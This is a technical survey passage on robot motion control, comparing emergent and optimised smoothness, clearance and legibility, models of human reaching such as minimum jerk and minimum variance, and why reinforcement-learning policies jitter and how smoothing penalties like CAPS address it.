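# Smoothness, collision avoidance and legibility in robot motion: behaviours that emerge without being optimised, and why they are hard to specify

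## What a controller is told to do, and what it does besides

A robot controller is the program that turns what a robot senses into movement. Its designer builds it around an objective, a quantity that the controller should maximise or minimise, such as the time a robot arm needs to reach a target. The controller produces a trajectory, which is the path the robot takes together with its timing. Many trajectories can score about equally well on one objective, but people who share a room with the robot want its motion to be smooth, to avoid them and the furniture, and to show early on where it is heading. Often the objective contains no term for any of these qualities. Some robots move well without such terms, but others do not, and adding the terms can cause new problems. Work on the problem comes from motion planning (first formally defined in the 1970s), machine learning, and the study of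 how people and robots work together.

### An arm reaching for a cup

In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) had a robot and a person fill tea orders together. The robot's arm fetched one of several cups from a table, and the person had to work out from the arm's motion which cup it was reaching for in order to gather the right ingredients. Designers have three common ways of getting the arm to the cup.

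A planner computes the whole path before the arm moves. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a search through a configuration space, where each point represents a posture of the arm, defined by all its joint angles. The postures that keep the arm clear of obstacles form the free space, and the planner has to find an unbroken path through it from the current posture to one that grasps the cup. A widely used method, the rapidly-exploring random tree (RRT), starts a tree at the current posture. It then picks a posture at random, finds the nearest one already in the tree, and adds a short step from there towards the random one, provided the step causes no collision. It repeats this until a branch reaches the goal, then traces the path back along the branches. The procedure does not favour short or graceful paths. In the tea experiment, the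 arm twisted and turned on its way to the cup even after a clean-up stage had shortened the path, but Dragan and colleagues had deliberately picked the hardest to read from a small set of such paths.

Other planners start with a rough trajectory and improve it by optimising an objective function. *cuRoboV2* (2026) describes one for robots with many joints. Its objective typically covers smoothness and energy, while avoiding collisions is a hard constraint, which every acceptable trajectory must meet.

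Reinforcement learning produces a policy, usually a neural network that maps observations to actions. After each action the training program issues a reward, a number that scores the step. For the cup it could be minus the distance between hand and cup, so that being closer is always better. By trial and error, training adjusts the network to increase the expected total

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

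where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The designer never describes a path.

Imitation learning starts from recorded demonstrations, such as a person steering the arm to the cup a few hundred times. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, training adjusts a network until its action in each recorded situation is close to the demonstrator's. The objective measures only the difference between the two actions and has no term that refers to the cup. The arm reaches the cup because the demonstrator did, and it picks up the demonstrator's other habits in the same way. The copying is fragile because small errors add up and carry the arm into positions that no demonstration covers.

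### Intentional and emergent behaviour

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2020) divide robot behaviours into two classes in *RoCUS*, a paper mainly about a method for finding situations in which a controller behaves in a chosen way. Intentional behaviours are those the controller explicitly optimises through its objective, and emergent behaviours are those the objective does not specify. Getting the hand to the target is intentional in every arm controller they examine, whether the target is the goal of a search or the controller is rewarded for being near it. Collision avoidance, smoothness and legibility are their standard examples of typically emergent behaviours, which they consider just as important for safe deployment as intentional ones.

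Smooth motion has no sudden changes of speed or direction. Engineers commonly use jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, to measure how far a motion is from smooth. Clearance is the distance between the robot and the nearest obstacle, and a collision occurs when that distance reaches zero. Legible motion lets an observer infer the robot's goal early and correctly.

People easily confuse legibility with predictability, which is how well a motion matches what an observer who already knows the goal expects. If two cups stand side by side, a straight reach for the right-hand one is predictable, but for the first half of the movement it looks much like a reach for the left-hand one. An arm that first swings out to the right takes a longer path but reveals its goal sooner. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) defined the two properties separately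 in mathematical terms and found in experiments that they can conflict.

If the objective does not directly produce an emergent behaviour, something else must explain its form. Zhou and colleagues name three sources: the robot's mechanics, randomness in training, and the model's inductive bias, which is its built-in tendency to favour some solutions over others.

Their simulated arm shows the effect of mechanics. It has seven joints and works at a table with a T-shaped divider on it, reaching for targets under the top of the T, to the left or right of the upright. Because the arm is asymmetrical, obstacles restrict its configuration space more on the right than on the left. Although nobody programmed the RRT planner to prefer the left, it could take the arm straight to some of the targets there, while every target on the right needed at least one intermediate posture.

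One example of behaviour that arises from randomness comes from a policy trained by imitation to steer a point-like robot across a flat arena full of obstacles. The robot passed the obstacles mostly on the left. The network's design treats left and right alike, and restarting the analysis many times gave the same result, so Zhou and colleagues attribute the bias to randomness in how they generated the demonstrations and trained the network.

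The paper gives no example that it labels inductive bias, but a design decision in an appendix comes close. Some demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right. A network that outputs one heading and is trained to minimise squared error would average the two and drive straight into the obstacle. The paper's network instead chooses among 100 separate headings. Neither design has a term for collisions in its objective, yet the single-heading network would hit obstacles that the other mostly steers around.

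The list of sources probably leaves out the preparation of training data. The same policy also passed very close to obstacles because of how its demonstrations were smoothed. To make the demonstrated paths smooth before training, the designers repeatedly replaced each point with the midpoint of its neighbours, which also pulled the paths tight around the obstacles.

Elsewhere in science, "emergent" usually describes a pattern that many interacting parts form together, like a flock of starlings turning without a leader. In robotics, it can also describe the behaviour of a single body. *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (Heess, TB and colleagues, 2017) applied the word to individual simulated bodies that learned to jump and crouch when rewarded mainly for moving forward. Even a single robot arm's behaviour can be emergent in this sense, as long as no term in the arm's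 objective measures that behaviour.

A side effect is an unscored consequence of pursuing the objective. An arm's habit of passing a centimetre from a vase is emergent behaviour, whereas a vase knocked to the floor is a side effect. Side effects can also be harmless, like the slight draught the arm makes.

### The same clearance under two labels

Whether a behaviour counts as intentional depends on the robot's objective, so you can't tell just by watching the robot. Collision avoidance is emergent for an arm trained only on its distance to a cup, but intentional for a planner, because it is part of the problem the planner is given. Even then, nobody may have chosen how much clearance the planner leaves. An RRT checks only whether a step collides, so it accepts a near miss as readily as a wide berth. Gammelli and colleagues describe some planners that optimise clearance by building a network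 of routes as far as possible from all obstacles, and others that build a network of shortest routes, where clearance is incidental. Two arms could therefore pass the same vase at the same distance of five centimetres, one because of its objective and the other because of where the obstacles happened to be.

The difference shows when conditions change. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated arm to reach targets around two pillars, using two versions of the reward. The policy received no information about the pillars as it moved. It could pick up their usual positions only through the rewards and penalties of training. In the plain version the reward penalised collisions and nothing short of a collision. Since every step also had a cost, the cheapest route ran along the pillar's surface, and the trained arm came within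 9.6 mm of it. The other version added a penalty for being near a pillar at all. With $d$ as the clearance in centimetres, the penalty for each pillar is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{8-d}{8}\right)^2$$

whenever $d$ is between 0 and 8. It is at its full value at the surface, a quarter of that at 4 cm, and zero from 8 cm outwards. Arms trained with this term kept at least 47.9 mm away, on paths about 19% longer.

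Hao then increased the pillars' radius from the 3 cm used in training to as much as 5.5 cm. The arms with the proximity term still reached the target without a collision in more than 88% of attempts at every size. Without the term, the success rate fell below 10% at the largest size. The emergent 9.6 mm margin had been enough for the training pillars, and the reward did not favour a larger one. Raising the collision penalty by a factor of 25 to 50 was a poor substitute for the proximity term, producing a margin in only one or two of ten training runs. This is a single simulated task, and the margin does not grow with the pillar. Still, the comparison is unusually direct because only the reward differs.

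### Writing the property into the objective

Hao's result suggests that one can simply find the missing property and add a term for it. Whether this works in other cases depends on whether the property can be measured, how much weight it should have relative to the task, and whether the measure stays valid once a controller optimises it.

Clearance is a distance, but the score depends on how it is summarised. Zhou and colleagues average it along the whole path, while Hao reports the minimum. An arm that stays half a metre away for most of its reach and then scrapes a shelf scores well on the average. Legibility is much harder to measure because it depends on what an observer thinks, so Zhou and colleagues use simple stand-ins. For the arm, they measure how far the hand strays towards the wrong side of the divider. By that measure, they found no illegible motion in 2,000 targets from a policy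 trained with reinforcement learning, which they had mostly expected because its reward was distance to the target. This is a fair example of a desirable property emerging without being optimised, but the measure can only tell left from right, so it can't assess legibility when two cups stand on the same side. For the robot in the arena, they score how well its heading lines up with the direction of the goal, so a straight line gets the highest score. With two neighbouring cups, a straight line is the motion that Dragan and colleagues class as predictable but ambiguous.

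A designer has to weigh each property against the task on a common scale. The 19% longer path gave Hao's arm about 38 mm of extra clearance, which is worthwhile if the pillar might be a person and wasteful if the arm works alone in a cage. A penalty can also be so large that the robot no longer does the task. *Trajectory First* (2025) reports an experiment in which a simulated robot had to press a button. When the researchers greatly increased the penalty for collisions, an existing training method produced policies that never touched the button. An arm reaching for a cup could fail the same way, since it has to touch the cup. In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) warn of a similar problem when people work beside robots. Robots built only to avoid contact may stop or withdraw so often that working with them becomes impossible.

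The weights in a reward don't always have to be exact. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) tested rewards for simulated human arm movements and found that a fairly wide range of weights worked. With no penalty on effort, changing the weight on distance across three orders of magnitude made hardly any difference. However, too large a weight on effort made the task fail. This fits the button experiment, since in both cases the dangerous term is the one an arm can satisfy by doing nothing.

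A measure may be a valid indicator of a property over the motions a robot ordinarily makes, but stop being valid once an optimiser searches for the highest score. Gammelli and colleagues caution that optimisation can exploit a reward or cost in ways its designer did not want. Researchers call this reward hacking when the robot earns its reward by meeting the literal specification in a way that defeats its purpose. Pagliarani and colleagues treat their own estimates of predictability as proxies that should be checked in new conditions and against what people report and do.

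Besides the terms for pillars and progress, Hao's reward has a smoothness penalty that applies to changes in the size of the commanded movement but not to changes in its direction. Hao chose this to leave the arm free to steer around the pillars, but it also means that an arm zigzagging at constant speed would count as perfectly smooth. In this task, the penalty for each extra step discourages zigzagging anyway, so the omission may never matter, but it would in a task where zigzagging increased the total reward.

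## Human reaching: smooth movement as a by-product of accuracy

People reach smoothly although nobody wrote an objective for them, and for about forty years researchers have tried to work out which objective, if any, would produce their movements. Two of the best-known answers predict almost the same motion, even though one optimises only smoothness and the other does not include smoothness in its objective.

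When someone moves a hand from one point on a table to another, the hand follows a nearly straight path. Its speed rises to a single peak about halfway through and then falls, so a graph of speed against time looks like a symmetrical bell. Muscles and bones don't determine this shape, since the arm could reach the same point by infinitely many trajectories. When people reach while sitting on a slowly rotating platform, the rotation at first pushes their reaches off course, but after about 40 attempts the speed curve is almost back to normal. Patwardhan, Schofield and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant properties of upper limb movement trajectory control*, looked for the curve in 13 people, three of whom had an upper-limb difference. The participants moved a cursor either by reaching or by tensing forearm muscles, which an ultrasound probe tracked, both with and without sight of the cursor.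 Bell-shaped curves appeared in every condition, though people were less accurate when they couldn't see the cursor.

### Smoothness as the objective

Flash and Hogan (1985), in *The coordination of arm movements*, proposed that people make the smoothest movement available. Their minimum-jerk model gives every possible movement a cost and picks the cheapest. For a hand moving in a plane for a time $d$, the cost is

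$$C=\frac{1}{2}\int_0^d\left[\left(\frac{d^3x}{dt^3}\right)^2+\left(\frac{d^3y}{dt^3}\right)^2\right]dt.$$

The third derivative of position is jerk, and squaring it makes one violent jolt cost more than several mild ones.

Duarte, in *The minimum jerk hypothesis*, works through the solution. The cheapest movement is a fifth-order polynomial in time. It has six coefficients, and six conditions fix them: the hand's position, speed and acceleration at the start and at the end, with speed and acceleration zero both times. If $s=t/d$ is the fraction of the time that has elapsed, the result is

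$$x(s)=x_0+(x_f-x_0)\,(10s^3-15s^4+6s^5).$$

The other coordinate, $y$, follows the same formula, so the path is a straight line. Differentiating gives the speed,

$$v(s)=\frac{x_f-x_0}{d}\;30\,s^2(1-s)^2,$$

which peaks at the halfway point at 1.875 times the mean.

In the model, a 10 cm reach lasting 0.5 seconds has a mean speed of 20 cm/s. A quarter of the way through the reach time, the hand has covered only about 1 cm and is moving at 21 cm/s. Halfway through, it has covered 5 cm and reaches its peak speed of 37.5 cm/s, which is 1.875 times the mean. At three quarters, it has covered about 9 cm and slowed to 21 cm/s. Duarte cites a measured ratio of peak to mean speed of about 1.75 for human reaches, so the model's peak is slightly too high.

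The model requires the movement's duration, $d$, as an input. For a straight reach of length $D$, the minimum value of the jerk objective is $360D^2/d^5$, so doubling the duration divides this value by 32. A controller that minimised only jerk and could choose its own duration would never arrive, because a slower movement would always score better.

### Accuracy as the objective

In 1998 Christopher Harris and Daniel Wolpert removed smoothness from the objective. They objected that nobody had given a principled reason for a brain to minimise jerk, or explained how it could estimate jerk and add it up over a whole movement. Missing a target, by contrast, has obvious drawbacks, and the brain can observe it directly. They therefore proposed a minimum-variance model, which minimises only how widely the hand's position would scatter over repeated attempts, measured during a short period after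 the hand should have arrived. Its one physiological assumption is signal-dependent noise, which is random error in the motor command that grows with the command's size. Recordings from motor neurons support this assumption, since the variation in their firing rises with the average rate, at 10 to 25% of it.

Such noise makes smooth movements more accurate. Suppose a command of size $u$ adds error with variance $ku^2$ to the hand's final position, where $k$ is a constant, and errors from different commands are independent, so their variances add. A reach that needs a total push of 2 could use one pulse of size 2, which adds a variance of $4k$. Two pulses of size 1 would add $2k$, and four pulses of size one half would add only $k$. Abrupt changes of speed need large commands, so they add more error than gradual changes. A controller optimised only to hit the target will therefore spread its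 effort out, which makes the movement smooth.

The calculation leaves out braking and the different effects that early and late pushes have on the arm's final position. Harris and Wolpert included both in computer models of the eye and the arm, and searched for the commands that gave the least scatter. For the eye, they compared the result with bang-bang control, which applies the full command in one direction and then in the other. In a 10-degree eye movement lasting 50 milliseconds, both methods brought the eye to its target on time, but bang-bang control produced a lopsided speed curve and more scatter afterwards.

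For a simple one-joint arm, the least-scatter movement had a bell-shaped speed curve. Harris and Wolpert then doubled and halved the arm's inertia, its viscosity and the response times of its muscles, one at a time, and the curve barely changed. This is consistent with how people recover the same curve when they get used to moving with a load. A two-joint arm also produced bell-shaped speed curves, and its paths bent gently like those of real hands, whereas the minimum-jerk path is straight.

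The model also reproduced two regularities that it was not built around. One is Fitts's law, which relates the duration of a reach $T$ to the distance $A$ and the width of the target $W$:

$$T=a+b\log_2\left(\frac{2A}{W}\right).$$

Halving the target's width adds a fixed amount of time $b$, as does doubling the distance. In the model, a smaller target allows less scatter, so the commands have to be gentler and the reach slower. People also slow down on tight curves when they draw, with speed roughly proportional to the cube root of the curve's radius. A simulated arm tracing ellipses gave an exponent of 0.32, close to one third.

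How much depends on the square in $ku^2$? If the variance is $ku^p$ instead, splitting a push of 2 into $n$ equal pulses gives a total of

$$n\,k\left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^p=2^p\,k\,n^{1-p},$$

which shrinks as $n$ grows only if $p$ is greater than 1. At $p=0$ every pulse adds the same noise whatever its size, so a few big pulses are best. Simulations of whole reaches with exponents from 0 to 3 show a similar pattern. The movements drift away from human ones as $p$ approaches 0 and change little at the higher values. Fitts's law is more delicate, and the simulations reproduced it only at $p=2$. Since measurements of the exponent in real muscles vary widely, the smooth curve is the safer of the two predictions.

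Without noise, every trajectory that ends on the target is equally accurate, so optimising for accuracy alone doesn't favour smooth ones. If the movement must also be fast, bang-bang control is best. A controller that minimises jerk would move smoothly in either case. The smoothness of the minimum-variance arm depends on noise in its muscles, which a simulated robot's motors may not have. Jitter, a rapid back-and-forth in the commands, is a common fault of trained policies.

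Fischer, Bachinski and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement learning control of a biomechanical model of the upper extremity*, took a similar approach using reinforcement learning. Their simulated arm could move in seven ways at the shoulder, elbow, forearm and wrist. The reward penalised only the time taken to touch a target with the index finger, and the simulation added both signal-dependent and constant noise to the commands. Because this reward doesn't distinguish better attempts from worse ones until the finger reaches the target, training began with targets 60 cm across and shrank them to less than 2 cm as the policy improved. In a test of 6,500 reaches, the finger hit every target, the durations followed Fitts's law closely, and almost all the speed curves were bell-shaped. The smoothness emerged without being rewarded, but noise may not be the only cause, because the model's muscles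 responded gradually to commands and would have softened abrupt ones anyway.

### Leaving harmless errors alone

Both models pick out one best trajectory, but noise will push a real arm off it. Todorov and Jordan argue in *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement* that the usual engineering solution, a controller that tracks the planned path and corrects every deviation, is generally wasteful. An optimal controller that can sense its own errors corrects only those that interfere with the task, because correcting the others takes effort and adds signal-dependent noise without any benefit.

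To make this exact, they use the cost-to-go $v(x)$, which is the lowest expected cost of finishing the task from state $x$. A deviation is redundant if it leaves $v$ unchanged. For a broad class of systems, the best command is

$$u^*=-R^{-1}B^{\top}\nabla v(x),$$

where $B$ describes how commands move the arm and $R$ how costly they are, including the noise they add. The command depends on the slope of $v$. Wherever $v$ is flat, being slightly off course makes no difference to the task, and the controller does nothing about it.

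In one of their simulations, two points, like two fingertips, start 20 cm apart and must stop at the same place, which can be anywhere. The controller kept the gap between them small at the end of every trial but let the meeting point vary considerably between trials, because if both points drift 2 cm to the left, they still meet and need no correction. In another simulation, a point had to pass through two intermediate targets on its way to a third. Its path varied least at the targets, and making one target smaller reduced the variation there.

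Todorov and Jordan note in the same paper that following a prescribed path adds many requirements that the task itself does not have. They prove that when weight moves from one term of an objective to the others, the new optimal controller does worse, or at best no better, on the term that lost weight. A smoothness or path-following term may be worth having, but adding one to a controller that was already optimal for the task cannot improve task performance and may reduce it.

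People may not always follow the principle. *Practice reduces task relevant variance modulation and forms nominal trajectory* reports that in skilled, fast movements the variation depended more on the hand's speed than on what the task required. It suggests that practice leaves the brain with a stored path, which would make well-practised movements more like those produced by the engineer's tracking controller.

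### Doubts about the noise

The minimum-variance account assumes that noise grows with force. Many models place the source of this noise in the muscle, where motor units (each a nerve cell together with the muscle fibres it drives) fire irregularly and produce force in separate twitches. In *Force variability is mostly not motor noise*, Nagamori, Laine and colleagues (2021) tested this explanation with a more detailed simulation of a shin muscle with 200 motor units. It included the stretchiness of the tendon and the way twitches fuse into a steady pull at higher firing rates. The simulated noise was too small to explain most of the variation in human force, and it did not keep growing with force. The researchers attribute most of the variation to how the nervous system controls the muscle, including its feedback loops.

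This weakens one explanation of signal-dependent noise more than it weakens the model. The argument about the pulses holds wherever the error arises, as long as larger commands are less repeatable. It would weaken the argument more if people could adjust the variation to suit the task, because the variation would then be partly a product of the control strategy and not a fixed limit on it. Nagamori and colleagues point to evidence that people can do this.

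Some of the error may also arise before the movement begins. *Neuromotor Noise, Error Tolerance and Velocity-Dependent Costs in Skilled Performance* summarises two conflicting findings. Brain recordings traced about half of the variation in reaching speed to the preparation of the movement, while a behavioural study attributed the variation to its execution. *High-fidelity musculoskeletal modeling* partly supports the preparation account, based on recordings from monkeys that reached for large and small targets. It rejects the idea that signal-dependent noise alone explains Fitts's law, but does not rule out a role for such noise.

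### One curve, several objectives

The same curve can also come from saving energy. In *The energetic basis for smooth human arm movements*, Wong, Cluff and colleagues (2021) measured the oxygen that ten people used while swinging their arms back and forth between targets. As the swings became faster, the researchers made them shorter, so that the mechanical work per second stayed almost constant. Energy use still rose from about 5 to 19 watts as the frequency increased from 0.58 to 1.36 swings per second. The researchers attributed the increase to switching muscle force on and off quickly, which requires the muscle to pump more calcium.

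They then calculated how to make a single 30 cm reach in 0.65 seconds using the least energy. The resulting speed curve had a correlation of 0.99 with the human one. By this account, jerky movement wastes energy, so smoothness is again a by-product, this time of saving energy. However, the calculation required the hand's acceleration to be zero at both ends, which ruled out the most abrupt starts and stops in advance. The result also depends a good deal on how effort is measured. *Direction-dependent arm kinematics reveal optimal integration of gravity cues* counted only the mechanical work done by the muscles, and had to add a separate smoothness term because minimising effort alone usually fails to produce smooth motion.

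Wong and colleagues accept that their results can't separate energy from accuracy, and suggest that accuracy may govern fast, precise reaches and energy the slower ones. So a bell-shaped curve is compatible with minimising jerk, scatter or energy. The findings of Patwardhan and colleagues are ambiguous in the same way. The curve persisted across their conditions, which they take as support for the idea that the brain plans smooth movements, but an arm that minimised scatter would also keep its curve when its mechanics changed.

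Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the objective that would best explain observed behaviour. Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to recordings of 15 people pointing at a vertical bar from five starting postures. Their program chose weights for seven candidate costs and could change them during the movement. A single set of changing weights, shared by all the people and postures, predicted the joint angles with an average error of about 11 degrees, against 15 for an earlier method with fixed weights. The dominant cost was joint acceleration, especially near the start and end of the reach.

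That is a real gain in prediction, but it's weak evidence about what people are optimising. The seven candidate costs measure speed, acceleration, torque, the change in torque, and energy in various forms. None measures scatter at the target, so the method could not have identified accuracy as the goal, even if it were the only one. If people do minimise scatter, their movements will have low acceleration as a result, and a search restricted to these seven costs may well identify minimising acceleration as the goal.

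Testing models on different tasks is more informative than fitting one reach more closely. For example, minimum variance predicts that small targets take longer to reach, which minimum jerk does not explain. Researchers still keep proposing new objectives. Katayama (2025), in *Computational model to reproduce fingertip trajectories and arm postures*, minimises changes in muscle stress, while *Interpreting the kinematic theory of rapid human movement* argues that no single objective is enough and combines time, energy and smoothness. Neural evidence might eventually rule out some of these objectives, but Almani, Lazzari and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied sensorimotor control*, point out that the classic optimisation models can reproduce a movement without predicting how groups of neurons in each brain region contribute to it.

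## Jittery robots: when smoothness does not emerge from reinforcement learning

Simulated robots may lack the muscle noise that makes smooth movement useful for people, and policies trained on them by reinforcement learning often jitter.

In *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) flew a drone with Neuroflight, a policy trained in simulation with an elaborate reward designed to produce smooth control. On the real drone, its motor commands still oscillated fast enough to risk overheating the motors. The drone drew 22.87 amps on average, whereas a conventional controller followed the pilot's commands about as accurately on 8.07 amps.

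Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, add that oscillation wears out components and makes a robot unpleasant or, in severe cases, unsafe for its users. Oscillation can also make the robot fail at its task. In *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm had to bring its hand within 5 cm of a target and keep it there for a second. Ordinary policies averaged 88.5% success in simulation, but the best of them succeeded at only one of 36 targets on the real arm, where larger oscillations kept carrying the hand away.

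### Why trained policies jitter

The reward is often the same with and without jitter. Suppose a hand must follow a cup along a conveyor belt at 10 cm/s, and the policy sets the hand's speed 50 times a second. The reward is 1 for every step that ends with the hand within 1 cm of the cup. A constant command of 10 cm/s keeps the hand exactly on the cup. Commands that alternate between 20 and 0 cm/s put it 0.2 cm ahead after every odd step and level with the cup after every even one. Both policies earn 1 at every step, so training does not favour the constant command. If the reward were minus the distance in centimetres, the alternating commands would lose 0.1 per step on average, which is small compared with the differences that matter early in training.

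Exploration can push a policy towards jagged commands. To discover better actions, the training program adds random noise to the commands, then makes those that brought more reward than expected more likely. Because the noise is usually drawn afresh at each step, training tries jagged sequences, and some of them score well. Xie, Karol and Hodgins (2026), in *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty*, argue that training then fits the policy to these unnatural signals. However, exploration noise can't be the full explanation. On a pendulum task, Mysore and colleagues found much smoother results from two algorithms that build randomness into the policy than from two that add it from outside.

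A policy that reacts too strongly to its observations can jitter even without noise. Mysore and colleagues built a one-dimensional task in which the policy observes the gap $s$ between its position and a target, then moves by its chosen action $a$. The best action is $a=s$, but the trained policies behaved almost like a switch, pushing hard one way or the other. Overreaction causes oscillation because the policy overshoots the target. If $a=ks$, the next gap is $(1-k)s$, so $k=1$ closes it in one step. With $k=1.9$, a gap of 10 cm becomes −9 cm, then 8.1 cm, and the command changes sign at every step.

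Sensor noise makes this worse, because the policy multiplies it by the same factor. For a policy with many inputs and outputs, the Jacobian $J$ takes the place of $k$: it is a table of how much each command changes when each observation changes slightly. If the true state is $s$ and the sensor error is $\epsilon$, the commands change at the rate

$$\frac{da}{dt}=J\,\frac{ds}{dt}+J\,\frac{d\epsilon}{dt}.$$

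The first term includes the reactions the robot needs, while the second is pure jitter. Mysore and colleagues also noticed that networks were more prone to jitter when they could issue commands much faster than the body could respond.

Finally, extreme commands may really be optimal. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, show this for a body whose state changes by $f(s)+g(s)a$, with the command $a$ limited to between −1 and 1. Let $c(a)$ be the cost of effort and $q$ the value, in future reward, of a small push in the positive direction. At each moment the best command maximises

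$$q\,a-c(a).$$

Suppose a robot chooses a command $a$ between −1 and 1 to maximise $qa$ minus a penalty for effort. With no penalty, the objective is a straight line in $a$, so the best command is always 1 or −1, depending on the sign of $q$. A penalty of $|a|$ adds a third option, doing nothing when $q$ is between −1 and 1. Only a penalty such as $a^2$ makes moderate commands best, because the maximum is then at $a=q/2$ until $a$ reaches its limit of 1 or −1.

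Seyde and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice. They used four learning algorithms to train policies that could give each joint only its largest or smallest command. On standard simulated tasks, such as walking and running, these policies generally did about as well as unrestricted ones, many of which had drifted to the extremes anyway. The body's inertia probably smooths out the jumps between commands, so the simulated motion hardly suffers, but on a real robot the jumps would strain the motors.

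Extreme commands can produce a fast reach without jitter, since the reach may need only one switch from full acceleration to full braking. They cause jitter when the robot has to do something gentle. A policy restricted to extreme commands could swing up a pole on a cart and balance it, but it had to keep pushing at full strength to hold the pole there.

### Measuring smoothness

To penalise jitter or compare policies, researchers need a number for it. One option is jerk, which they calculate from the robot's motion. Xie and colleagues divide the mean jerk of each joint by its peak speed. A second is the mean squared difference between successive commands,

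$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert a_t-a_{t-1}\rVert^2.$$

A third breaks the commands down into waves of different frequencies. Xie and colleagues report the share of the commands' energy above 10 Hz, roughly the limit of human control. Mysore and colleagues use a frequency score,

$$Sm=\frac{2}{n f_s}\sum_{i=1}^{n}M_i f_i,$$

where $M_i$ is the size of the wave with frequency $f_i$, and $f_s$ is the number of commands per second. Lower is smoother, but scores from different tasks are not comparable.

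These measures can disagree about which of two motions is smoother. For example, two joints might each receive 50 commands a second, with one swinging 10 degrees either way once a second and the other trembling by half a degree either way 20 times a second. The tremble is smoother by mean squared change, at 0.45 against 0.79 for the swing. But all of its energy is above 10 Hz, the worst possible result by that measure, while the swing has none there. The two tie on the frequency score, because $10\times1=0.5\times20$. If the joints follow their commands exactly, the tremble has 400 times as much jerk, but a heavy arm would barely move in response to it, so its jerk can be low even while the motors overheat.

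### Adding smoothness to the reward

The most common remedy is to subtract a penalty such as $w\lVert a_t-a_{t-1}\rVert^2$ from the reward at each step. The shape of the penalty affects how it treats large corrections. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model*, compared two shapes on a different kind of machine, the ventilation of a simulated office. It had seven fans, each with settings from 0 to 3, and the penalties were

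$$\sum_d |a_{t,d}-a_{t-1,d}| \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_d \log\left(1+|a_{t,d}-a_{t-1,d}|\right),$$

where $d$ numbers the fans. Switching one fan from 0 to 3 in a single jump costs 3 under the absolute penalty, the same as three changes of 1. Under the logarithmic penalty the jump costs 1.39 and the three small changes cost 2.08, so one decisive correction is cheaper. A squared penalty has the opposite effect, charging 9 for the jump and 3 for the gradual change.

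Without a penalty, the squared changes in Yang and colleagues' own controller averaged 6.86 per step. The logarithmic penalty reduced this to 4.01 and the absolute penalty to 2.13, with almost no effect on energy use or comfort. The comparison somewhat favours the absolute penalty, because squaring the changes gives extra weight to big jumps, which the logarithmic penalty discourages less. Smoothing worsened energy use and comfort more in other controllers. For DreamerV3, an existing learning method, the absolute penalty halved the fluctuation but raised energy use from 149.4 to 155.0 kWh and the predicted share of dissatisfied occupants from 9.9% to 12.8%.

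*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) turns the penalty into a bonus for a legged robot with an arm. Each joint earns a share of

$$\exp\left(-\frac{|a_t-a_{t-1}|}{\sigma}\right),$$

which is 1 for no change and approaches 0 for large ones. Like the logarithm, it makes little further distinction between big changes and very big ones.

Any term in the reward works through trial and error, so the policy must find smoother behaviour by chance while exploration noise is making its commands jagged. The term must also be strong enough to matter beside the task. Xie and colleagues trained a simulated human figure to copy recorded motions, trying three weights on the squared penalty. At 0.01, the figure's walking commands were as jittery as with no penalty. At 1, walking became smooth, but the figure never learned a backflip.

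Penalties can also stop a policy from learning the task. Seyde and colleagues penalised large commands in versions of their tasks where the policy received reward only once it was doing well. Unrestricted policies learned to keep their commands small and received no reward, much like the robot that never pressed its button. Policies limited to extreme commands still solved the tasks, because they could not use smaller ones.

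### Adding smoothness to the policy's loss

Reinforcement learning adjusts a network to reduce a quantity called the loss, which it estimates partly from rewards. A penalty placed directly in the loss doesn't have to pass through those estimates, since the training program can calculate exactly how each of the network's weights affects it. In 2020 Mysore and colleagues used this in Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness (CAPS), the starting point for most later methods. It has two penalties,

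$$L_T=\lVert\pi(s_t)-\pi(s_{t+1})\rVert,\qquad L_S=\lVert\pi(s_t)-\pi(\bar s_t)\rVert,$$

where $\pi(s)$ is the policy's action in state $s$. The temporal penalty $L_T$ compares actions one step apart. The spatial penalty $L_S$ compares the action in the current state with the one in $\bar s_t$, an imaginary state made by adding a little random noise to the current one.

On the drone, ten separately trained CAPS policies drew 4.86 amps on average, and their frequency score was 96% lower than Neuroflight's. They were also trained with much simpler rewards. However, the average tracking error rose from 5.19 to 9.28 degrees per second, which was still acceptable for flying. With only the temporal penalty, the error was smaller, at 7.82, but the drone drew 7.59 amps. The spatial penalty alone lowered the current to 4.59 amps but raised the error to 14.85.

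Mysore and colleagues tried CAPS in simulation with four algorithms on four standard tasks, and it made the commands smoother in every combination. With one algorithm on the pendulum, the frequency score fell from 0.044 to 0.006, while the return, the total reward over an attempt, worsened from −153 to −173.

A simpler approach is to keep the policy unchanged and filter its output, for example by averaging recent commands, as engineers routinely do with conventional controllers. But a network trained without the filter may overcompensate when the body responds more slowly than usual. In the one-dimensional task, two filters caused mild overshoot and a third caused a complete loss of control. Xie and colleagues add that filters dull a robot's response to pushes.

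### Limiting how strongly the policy reacts

The spatial penalty in CAPS checks a few nearby states at random. A Lipschitz constraint covers all of them, requiring

$$\lVert\pi(x)-\pi(y)\rVert\le L\,\lVert x-y\rVert$$

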